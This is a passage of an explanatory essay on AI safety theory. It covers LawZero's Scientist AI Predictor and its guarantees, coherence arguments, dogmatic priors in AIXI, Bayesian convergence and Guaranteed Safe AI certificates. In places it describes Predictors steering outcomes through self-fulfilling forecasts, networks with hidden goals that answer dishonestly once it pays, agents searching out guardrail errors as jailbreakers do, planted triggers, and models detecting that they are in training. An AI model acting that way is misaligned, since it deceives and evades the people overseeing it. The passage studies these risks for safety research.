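A forecaster can be accurate and still meddle in the outcome it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and has to predict how the team will do. The player can make sure the prediction is right by predicting a loss and then throwing the game.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore require *consequence-invariant* training, in which no part of the process may reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. If engineers later observe the effects of a released answer, they may add them to the dataset for a new run, but they may not use them to choose between saved versions of the current network. Doing so would favor versions whose forecasts had come true, including self-fulfilling forecasts. The rule covers the training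 process but not the market, so a company could reintroduce this selection by dropping every Predictor its customers disliked.

Stated mathematically, the rule is that a consequence-invariant Predictor gives matching answers before and after any relabeling of future events that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. One such relabeling swaps heads and tails in every future coin flip. The posterior $P_n$ provably has this property, but a half-trained network usually doesn't. The requirement therefore applies to the training process, which must treat a network and its relabeled version alike.

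Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use a random walk to show what the property rules out. A marker on the number line moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor forecasts the chance that it moves up. If the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the actual chance of a step up, so any forecast in that range is correct once released. A Predictor could drive the marker to +10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the marker is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above, while still forecasting accurately.

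Up and down are mirror images in this setup, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to satisfy

$$Q(\text{up} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{up} \mid -z)$$

where $z$ is the marker's position and $Q$ is the Predictor's forecast. The forecasts at −5 and +5 must add up to 1.

| Strategy | Forecast of "up" at −5 | Forecast of "up" at +5 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Steer to +10 | 3/4 | 3/4 | No |
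| Steer to 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Yes |
| Steer to +10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 1/4 | 3/4 | Yes |

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out that steering to 0 is still possible. The last row shows a similar gap. If the harm were the marker reaching ten steps from 0 in either direction, the symmetry would not prevent a Predictor from causing it.

Real harms have even less symmetry to exploit, because a relabeling can only swap events with equal prior probability. Operators losing the ability to shut the system down, for example, is presumably less probable than their keeping it. For harms like this, the case for safety depends mostly on the rule against rewarding consequences and on a separate argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

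### How often training could produce a dangerous Predictor

Even if nothing in training rewards harm, a dangerous Predictor could still turn up by chance. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen harmful event by more than a set limit. They count the increase over the whole deployment and compare it with releasing nothing. Then they sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by *loss*, the training objective's measure of how far a Predictor is from $P_n$, and define two quantities:

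- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, among randomly initialized networks before training.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a cap on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

Their main theorem states that at every step of training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof is short. By definition, the dangerous fraction in each band after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, and the overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions. With invented numbers, the bound behaves like this:

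| $R_{\text{shell}}$ | $C_{\text{bad}}$ | Probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | one in a billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁹ | one in 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | one in 10 |
| 10⁻² | 1,000 | 1 (no guarantee) |

The bound can be much too pessimistic, because it uses the worst loss band even if training rarely ends there. Suppose one in 10,000 Predictors is dangerous at high loss and one in a million at low loss, and training multiplies these fractions by at most 50. The bound is then one in 200, even though a Predictor that ends at low loss has at most a one in 20,000 chance of being dangerous.

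Nobody has measured either factor, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues write that neither is directly computable in practice. They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation, which requires its guardrail to wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

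The result of that calculation is so small almost entirely because it assumes independence. A network answers every query with the same weights, so its mistakes tend to be correlated. A Predictor with a single blind spot for slow, friendly manipulation could approve all 10,000 turns, and the relevant fraction might then be closer to 1% than to $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the theorem gives no reason to think $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny.

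Their appendix offers a more careful argument, which includes an idealized case where the errors of the Predictors in a band point in random directions. Suppose a Predictor answers a million queries, a certain harm depends on 100 of them, and the harm occurs only if these 100 account for at least 1% of the Predictor's total squared error. On average they account for 0.01%. With $d = 10^6$, $v = 0.01$ and $r = 0.0001$, the fraction of Predictors that reach 1% is at most

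$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v \ln\frac{v}{r} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-r}\right)\right] \approx 10^{-7{,}861}$$

Suppose that the shared weights leave the network only 1,000 independent ways to go wrong, and that 100 of these affect the harm. The average Predictor then has 10% of its error in those 100, well above the 1% that the harm requires, so the bound no longer applies. The result therefore depends on how many independent ways a real network can go wrong and how many of them affect a given harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that are common among networks with the same loss.

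The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training has no signal pointing toward dangerous Predictors. It could concentrate on them only through an accidental link between danger and what does guide training, such as gradients. Researchers could look for such links by checking whether gradients help predict which networks fail a proxy test for danger. They could also train many networks and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not establish it, partly because $R_{\text{shell}}$ describes random networks at every level of loss, including levels that an untrained network would almost never reach.

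The same paper has a simpler result for readers who doubt these arguments. As computing power grows without limit, the Predictor approaches $P_n$, and the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses $P_n$ directly. This result does not need $C_{\text{bad}}$, but it applies only in the limit, not to the networks developers would actually have.

### Safety relative to the posterior

The definition of a dangerous Predictor takes the probability of harm from $P_n$. The robot that underestimated how many bridges are weak put the risk of a collapse at 0.0009, when it was really about 0.046. A Predictor that reproduced the robot's posterior exactly would have a loss of zero, and it would also count as safe if the designers' limits allowed a risk of one in 1,000.

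Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add a condition called *guardrail adequacy*. It requires that the guarded system would stay within the limit on harm over its whole deployment if the exact posterior replaced the network. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. Suppose the guardrail allows answers that each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases add up. After 1,000 answers, the probability of the disaster would rise from one in a million to about 2%. Developers would need a cap on the total increase, and the paper leaves the details of that cap to future work.

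Adequacy does not connect the posterior to the world, because the probability of harm in that condition also comes from $P_n$. A posterior that misses a hazard entirely will easily meet the condition. The connection has to come from premises about the inputs: that the true causal model is among those considered, that the prior is neutral, and that the data contain enough information about how the world works. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information for $P_n$ to capture the relevant hazards. They also set aside the possibility that somebody has rigged the prior or the data.

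The credible-set theorem of 2024 bounds the probability of harm under the true theory but requires the exact posterior, whereas the 2026 theorem allows an imperfect network but measures harm by the posterior. The 2024 guardrail used the most pessimistic plausible theory. The 2026 guardrail uses the Predictor's overall probability, which averages over theories, so a correct warning from a theory given low probability can fail to trigger it unless the designers set the threshold very low.

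LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the argument as resting on assumptions and not as an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, such as a wrong answer about a drug dose, which can kill someone without any coordination. It also does not cover deliberate misuse. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to seize power is probably now a more likely catastrophe than losing control of AI by accident. Groups of interacting Predictors and larger agents built on a Predictor are also outside the argument, and somebody still has to decide what counts as harm.

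### Forecasts that change the world

A forecast can be accurate even if releasing it changes the outcome, contrary to one objection. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 2% if the published forecast of failure is below 50%, and with probability 90% otherwise. A published forecast of either 2% or 90% would be accurate.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues answer by having the Predictor treat its own released output as an event in the world. For each possible forecast $q$, the Scaffold can query the Predictor for the probability that the bank would fail if $q$ were released, and look for a $q$ that matches that probability. If several match, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest probability of harm. If none match, it can release the closest one.

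This answer is good for accuracy, and it moves the choice between futures out of the network and into code that people can inspect. Everybody would pick the 2% forecast for the bank. But in an election or a currency crisis, the self-consistent forecasts could favor different people, and whoever writes the criteria would have real power over the outcome.

### Hidden goals

A reader's comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* disputes the 2025 claim that Scientist AI would have no awareness of its own situation. The reader argues that a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could arise wherever its model of the world didn't match reality, even if it had no hidden goals and never made an inaccurate prediction. The Predictor in the 2026 design has to forecast the effects of its own answers, so the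 design now relies on never rewarding those effects instead of on the system being unaware of itself.

The most worrying objection is that training could produce a network with goals of its own, which gives honest-looking answers until a dishonest one is useful. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into sentences, and that the Predictor's probabilities for those sentences feed into the final answer. An explanation that did not support its conclusion would make these probabilities inconsistent, and training penalizes inconsistency. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, because a network could have knowledge that it never expresses in language. For that case they rely again on the argument that coordinated deception is rare among networks with the same loss, which depends on the two factors that nobody has measured.

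### Turning the Predictor into an agent

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method for building one has practical and theoretical flaws. A predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the one most likely to succeed. Bengio now presents this as an advantage, because companies want agents, and he believes that similar mathematics can make such an agent safe.

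Bengio said in the interview that the main difficulty is still that a much smarter agent could search for the guardrail's mistakes, as people search for prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. The 2026 theorem offers little protection against this because it concerns how often training produces a Predictor whose errors line up. A searching agent can line up the errors of an ordinary Predictor by choosing which questions to ask it. Bengio proposes that the Predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject an action when the estimated reliability is low. This helps if the estimates are accurate, but a clever agent will look for wrong answers that the Predictor rates as reliable.

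*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would forecast the effects, and a separate layer would compare the forecast with fixed safety thresholds. Independent verification and operational controls would cover the rest of the system. This role seems reasonable for a Predictor because its own guarantee leaves so much out.

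### Cost and timing

Critics also doubt that LawZero can build a competitive system in time to matter. Wiblin, in a summary of the interview, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million and would need billions to build a frontier model. Bengio replied that the design can reuse existing network architectures, training techniques and raw data, and that it might be more capable than current models because it learns to explain what it reads. Wiblin was skeptical, since companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models better. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the leading companies are too busy competing to try a different method. The mathematics has been public since July, but it does not address how capable a Predictor would be at a given cost, which can only be learned by building one.

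In late November 2026, LawZero's publication list, *Research*, still included no prototype of the Predictor and no measured results for one. The closest thing to an experiment was a study of ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When researchers disturbed the models' internal activity during a particular sentence, the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use one of these disturbances during training, the study raises the possibility that a model could tell from its own activity that it is in training, whatever text it is reading.

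According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. The cheapest way to build one would be to adapt an existing language model. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues rule out this approach for the Predictor itself, although they think such experiments could provide useful evidence. An existing model may already have picked up human drives from the text it was trained to imitate. $R_{\text{shell}}$ describes randomly initialized networks, so it could not be used to estimate how often such a model is dangerous.

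## The view that coherence rules out almost no behavior

Bengio's guarantees depend on a reasonable prior and a sound definition of harm. Some researchers argue that without these, coherence rules out almost no behavior. Whatever an agent does, we can write down a utility function that makes its action the best choice. Even if designers get the utility function right, a strange enough prior can justify almost any habit.

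### A utility function for every behavior

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that every system maximizes the expected value of some utility function, even a system that pursues nothing. He was replying to a popular argument that advanced AI would be dangerous. According to that argument, a very intelligent system would not let anyone exploit it, so it would maximize expected utility, so it would pursue some goal relentlessly, collecting resources and resisting shutdown. Shah objected to the last step, because a system can maximize expected utility without pursuing a goal.

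Imagine a robot that lies on the ground and twitches in a fixed pattern. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the next action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is what the robot does after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score 0 at some step, so the robot gets the highest possible total. A variant of this utility function assigns 1 to the robot's complete history and 0 to every other history. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow both functions because they don't specify which outcomes an agent must rank highly.

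We can't use this function to predict the robot's behavior, because we have to know what the robot does before we can write the function down. We could write a function in the same way for a robot that drives onto every weak bridge it can find. If we learn only that an agent is coherent, we can't infer whether it will seek power.

Philosophers have long held that consistency does not make anyone good. David Hume wrote in 1739 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in his orthogonality thesis (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Kantians such as Christine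 Korsgaard disagree in the case of people, arguing that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. But consistency in their sense requires much more than satisfying the axioms of decision theory.

Economists who want to use coherence accept the same limit. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the axioms to test and train language models. A model that passed every test would act as if it had some prior and some utility function, but Andrews warns that both "could be terrible".

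### If only outcomes count

The twitching robot's utility function looks like cheating because it scores the robot's own movements, whereas a normal goal is about results, such as how many people get across the river. If we decide in advance what counts as a result, coherence does rule out some behavior.

Suppose apples cost $2 and pears cost $1 on Monday, and a shopper buys four apples for $8. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys four pears for $8. On both days the shopper could have bought the other day's basket for $4 and spent the remaining $4 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, no utility function over baskets of fruit can explain both purchases. Andrews bases one of his tests on Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem that a set of purchases fits some utility function over baskets exactly when it contains no such conflict, either directly or through a chain of comparisons.

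The shopper's purchases could still be coherent in two ways. The shopper might like apples on Mondays and pears on Tuesdays, or might not care about fruit at all, in which case every purchase is as good as any other. Afriat's theorem rules out the second case by assuming that for every basket, some similar basket is better. Ruling out both cases requires an assumption about what the shopper wants, which the axioms do not supply.

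John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) uses a restriction of this type. The theorem assumes a deterministic world and an agent whose values depend only on the state of the world at some final time. This rules out valuing particular twitches along the way, but the agent could still prefer a collapsed bridge to a sound one, because both are possible final states.

Another way to disqualify the twitching robot is to require that its utility function be useful for predicting its behavior. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests calling a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it, or the most convenient way for us to predict it, treats it as maximizing expected utility. The robot fails this test because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is much shorter than one that models the whole world and works out that twitching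 is best. We would call a chess program goal-directed, though, because it is easier to predict its moves by asking which one would win than by working through its code by hand.

Shah answered that many people find it easiest to predict what their laptops will do by imagining that the laptops want something, yet these people have no reason to fear that their laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to defining goals by convenience. It does not defeat the shortest-program definition, but that definition depends somewhat on the programming language. The definition is also hard to apply to a system nobody has built yet, since we would need to know how the system behaves before we could look for the shortest program that predicts it.

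### Pressure toward coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts Shah's construction but thinks people conclude too much from it. Even if coherence excludes no behavior, it can make some behaviors more likely than others. And an agent whose behavior fits some utility function may still be incoherent if that function has nothing to do with what the agent wants.

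In one of her examples, an assistant program signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Some utility function fits these choices, such as one that rewards saying yes to offers. But if the program's goal is for its user to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program and its designers then both have a reason to change how it behaves, and less wasteful programs may drive it out of the market.

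Grace's argument depends on preferences existing inside the agent, separate from its behavior. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second couple to eventually settle the argument and drive off.

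She also expects the repairs to be small. A buyer who values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to start caring about one exact sequence of purchases. If so, agents under this pressure will want roughly what they wanted before and get more of it.

This seems right for systems that already have something like preferences. Shah was disputing an earlier step, from intelligence to having any goals at all, so the two positions are largely compatible. Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure is no reason to expect safety, because it makes an agent better at pursuing its goals without improving the goals. Grace thinks it increases risk at least slightly.

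### Avoiding exploitation without being coherent

The pressure Grace describes applies only where incoherence leaves an agent worse off. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that one important kind of incoherence need not leave an agent worse off.

The completeness axiom requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were exactly indifferent, it would prefer the egg once a dollar was added. If the dollar makes no difference, the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this agent, because the egg and the album would need equal utilities, and the egg with the dollar would then need a higher utility than the album, even though the agent doesn't prefer it to the album.

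A money pump can exploit such agents. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar and swaps them for the album, since it has no preference between the two. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar poorer. Thornley points out that the agent's preferences don't force it to make either trade. It could follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. The rule also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided it has no inconsistent strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

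Shah responded with a small theorem showing that if an agent has a price for every swap and nobody can money-pump it, then its preferences cannot be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The complete class theorem comes closest to the result people want, since it shows that an agent avoids dominated policies only by maximizing expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

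The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the opposite view in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He argues that some money pumps work even on agents with foresight, and that trying to escape them by resolutely sticking to a plan creates other problems. But he is asking what rationality requires, and an engineer could program Thornley's rule into a system whether or not philosophers consider it rational. If the rule works, we can infer even less about a system's behavior from knowing that it is hard to exploit than from knowing that it is coherent.

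### A prior that locks in any habit

Even if the designers have the objective exactly right, so that the agent's reward measures what they want, the agent's prior can still lead it to behave very badly.

The clearest results are about AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and that no computer can run. AIXI is coherent, and its objective is discounted future reward. Its prior rules out no computable environment and favors shorter programs, as does the prior Bengio suggests. AIXI therefore follows Bengio's advice to make the hypothesis class enormous about as fully as possible, and realizability holds if the real world is computable.

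But the length of a program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. Many different priors therefore count as universal. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some of these priors make AIXI behave very badly.

A small example contains the main idea. A robot has a habit that pays 0.4 at every step. An alternative really pays 1 at every step. The robot considers two hypotheses: with probability 0.9, any departure from the habit brings zero reward forever, and with probability 0.1, the alternative pays 1. By its own reckoning, departing is worth

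$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$$

per step, and the habit is worth 0.4. The robot keeps to the habit and receives 0.4, as both hypotheses predicted. Its posterior is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1} = 0.9$$

and after a million steps it will still be 0.9. The robot loses 0.6 at every step, never sees any evidence of this, and is perfectly coherent throughout.

The robot won't try the alternative even once to find out whether it is better, because if the first hypothesis is true, one attempt ruins it permanently. A milder fear would not stop it. Suppose the robot thinks that after a bad departure it would lose only one step's reward and could then return to the habit, and that it values each step at 99% of the one before. One attempt is then worth $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.99 \times 0.4 \approx 0.456$ per step on average. This is more than the habit's 0.4, so the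 robot makes the attempt and discovers the better option.

Leike and Hutter turn the permanent fear into a general theorem. Take any computable policy $\pi$, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program could follow, and any number $\varepsilon$ above zero. Then some universal prior makes AIXI follow $\pi$ for as long as $\pi$ has an expected reward above $\varepsilon$. They construct it by mixing two ingredients:

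$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is an ordinary universal mixture of environments, and $\nu$ is a copy that behaves like $\xi$ until the agent departs from $\pi$, and then gives zero reward forever. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two make the same predictions, so the weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$ stay in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$. A departure can earn reward only under $\xi$, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. (The robot's weights of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to $\varepsilon = 1/9$.) Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), has a version in which every environment gets its own copy that punishes departures.

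The change to the prior can be modest. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, every ordinary environment keeps 1/200 of its original weight, as if its program had become about one byte longer. Such a change adds at most a fixed number of errors for a system that only predicts, but it can harm an agent's behavior forever. Leike and Hutter give the example of guessing a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, so a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to that policy, even though guessing at random would earn 1/2. AIXI avoids this only if it maximizes the next reward alone, since the threat of later punishment then has no effect.

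A fair objection is that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. However, nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the method gives no stable answer. Requiring a short translation to and from some reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because the reference machine must still be chosen.

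The belief in permanent punishment can be reasonable. People who have never touched a high-voltage line still refuse to touch one, and their reasoning has the same form as the robot's. Whether the belief is prudent or dogmatic depends on whether the danger is real, and the robot cannot find that out by following its habit.

### An honor that every policy shares

Before 2015, researchers had proved several optimality results for AIXI. One was that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

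No rival can do at least as well as a policy $\pi$ in every environment in the class and better in some. A rival that did better somewhere would have to choose a different action from $\pi$ after some history. Some environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A short program can simulate this environment, so it is in the class, and $\pi$ gets more reward there than the rival. The argument works for any $\pi$, including one that does nothing.

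Another proof showed that AIXI has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. If AIXI has a suitable dogmatic prior and the measure uses a different one, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. If the measure uses certain priors, an agent that does nothing gets almost the top score.

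Recent work describes AIXI more carefully. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although other agents may do better in particular environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but notes that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

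### When evidence washes out a prior

Bayesians often reply that the prior hardly matters in the long run, because enough evidence will bring everybody to the same view. This sometimes happens. In a simulation from QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions*, two agents watch the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. One agent initially expects heads 11% of the time and the other expects it 89% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point.

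David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general theorem in 1962. Let $Q$ be the true process and $P$ the agent's overall probabilities. If every event with positive probability under $Q$ also has positive probability under $P$, a condition statisticians call *absolute continuity*, then with probability 1 the agent's forecasts converge to the true ones, for the whole future as well as for the next observation. Realizability guarantees absolute continuity, because an agent with prior $w > 0$ on the truth gives every event at least $w$ times its true probability.

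The condition is stricter than it sounds because it covers events involving infinitely many observations. Both agents in the simulation spread their priors smoothly over every possible bias of the coin, so each gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%. QuantEcon points out that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem therefore doesn't apply to this coin, and that the agents' agreement follows from a different theorem about well-behaved statistical models. When the condition fails, merging can fail completely, as with an agent that is certain a coin is fair and still forecasts 50% after a million heads.

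In more complicated models, the posterior can converge to the wrong distribution even when the prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the true one, however small. David Freedman constructed such a prior in 1963. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found that priors statisticians might use in practice can fail too. In one of their problems, which is to find the center of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape, the posterior swings forever between two wrong values for some true shapes. These examples are consistent with Doob's theorem, because the exact truth has a prior of zero and only its neighborhoods have positive probability. They are a reason not to assume that having a good approximation in the hypothesis class will always be enough.

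The economists Miller and Sanchirico take results of this kind to show the "inherent vacuity" of Bayesian updating on infinite sequences. They argue that a useful theory of learning has to begin with substantive restrictions on what people believe.

The dogmatic robot satisfies Blackwell and Dubins's condition, so its problem is different. It gives the truth a prior of 0.1, and its forecasts of what it will see are exactly right. But the theorem covers only the data the agent receives, and the robot chooses that data. Leike and Hutter make the same point about AIXI, which learns the value of its own policy but may never learn the value of any other policy.

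### Certain to find the truth

The philosopher Gordon Belot argues that a coherent agent also can't take the possibility of such failures seriously enough. The convergence theorems imply that a Bayesian agent is certain, before seeing any data, that its opinions will converge to the truth. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) argues that this makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory" ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

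For example, suppose an agent is asked whether an endless series of coin tosses will eventually become all tails, and it gives a positive probability to every sequence that does. An adversary shows it tails until it is 90% sure that only tails will follow, then shows it one head, then tails until it is 90% sure again, and so on. The correct answer is no, but the agent's confidence in the wrong answer returns to 90% infinitely often. Yet the agent assigns probability zero to meeting a sequence that keeps misleading it in this way.

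Belot shows that every Bayesian agent has a rich infinite family of sequences like this, and that they are typical for agents that are open-minded in a certain sense. He uses "typical" in a topological sense that ignores the agent's probabilities, so a Bayesian can answer that typical sequences need not be likely.

Elga (2015) gives another answer in *Bayesian humility*. The theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A Bayesian who rejects this rule is free to doubt that their opinions will converge. Simon Huttegger responds in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that the worry mostly goes away if we consider learning from a very large but finite number of observations.

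These replies may succeed in defending Bayesianism as a theory of rationality, but an agent's confidence that it will learn is still not evidence that it will. The value of a theorem that guarantees success with probability 1 depends on whose probability it is. The 2024 guardrail theorem is better in this respect because it uses the true theory's probabilities, but it has to assume realizability.

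### Making the agent explore

If the robot fails because it never tries anything new, we could make it explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds periods of deliberate exploration to AIXI. The average gap between its performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero, whichever universal prior it starts with.

Leike and Hutter doubt that anyone should want this. The "best possible performance" means the best the agent can do from wherever it has ended up. An agent in an inescapable trap with almost no reward can easily meet this standard, because nothing better is available. BayesExp also has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploration is much less of a problem in environments where no mistake is permanent. In one important class of these, which includes many video games but not a river crossing, Bayesian agents learn to act optimally without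 any extra exploration.

A supervised learning phase is gentler. An operator temporarily takes over the controls and makes the agent try things it would have avoided. A single step would be enough for the robot with the habit. It would receive a reward of 1 where the hypothesis of permanent punishment predicted 0, so its posterior on that hypothesis would fall from 0.9 to zero. Cohen and Hutter's mentor can correct their pessimistic agent similarly.

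But the operator has to know beforehand that the alternative is safe. A learning phase can only correct beliefs about things the operator is willing to try. Suppose the prior gives a high probability to the hypothesis that blowing up the city's main bridge will bring enormous rewards forever. No sensible operator would test this, so the agent could finish its training still believing it and then act on it. The designers would have to give that hypothesis a very low probability from the start.

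## The view that proof should cover the world model and the safety specification

A coherence proof leaves the prior and the objective to the designers' judgment. *Guaranteed Safe AI* is a family of proposals for formalizing more of that judgment. Developers would describe mathematically how an AI system affects the world and which effects are acceptable, then prove that the system stays within those limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were among the co-authors, and Russell and Tegmark had earlier applied the distinction between verification and validation to AI.

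### Why testing is not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Engineers later developed a better theory of bridges, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

Testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its restrictions within a day. A model could also contain a planted trigger that no tester could feasibly find. And test results carry over only to similar conditions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that may change if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Even if conditions stay the same, the inference is shaky, because a car that fails once per million miles on average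 has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues still want developers to test their systems. But they argue that developers of systems that could do great harm should also have to provide a quantitative guarantee, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

### A certificate for a pressure tank

The framework has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system, or each of its outputs, and produces a *certificate*, evidence that others can check. The certificate may be a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification.

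Suppose an AI system controls a tank whose pressure must never exceed 10 bar. Once a second, the system reads a gauge and either pumps gas in or vents gas out. It is a neural network that nobody understands, so engineers put a simple gate between it and the valves. The gate allows pumping only if the gauge reads 9.3 bar or less, and otherwise vents the tank.

The world model consists of three assumptions:

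- the gauge is never off by more than 0.2 bar;
- pumping raises the pressure by at most 0.5 bar within a second;
- venting never raises the pressure.

Suppose the pressure is at or below 10 bar at the start of some second. The system pumps only if the gauge reads at most 9.3, in which case the true pressure is at most 9.5 and can reach at most 10 during that second. If the tank vents, the pressure cannot rise. Either way, the tank begins the next second within the limit and the same argument applies, so a tank that starts within the limit stays there forever.

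This argument, called the certificate, holds however the developers trained the neural network and whatever the network tries to do, which is the main attraction of the framework. But it applies to the real system only if the world model is accurate. If the vent sticks, or the gauge reads half a bar too low, the pressure can pass 10 bar even if the proof has no errors. The specification may also be wrong. A corroded weld might give way at 8 bar, or the vented gas might poison someone downwind, even if the pressure stays within the limit.

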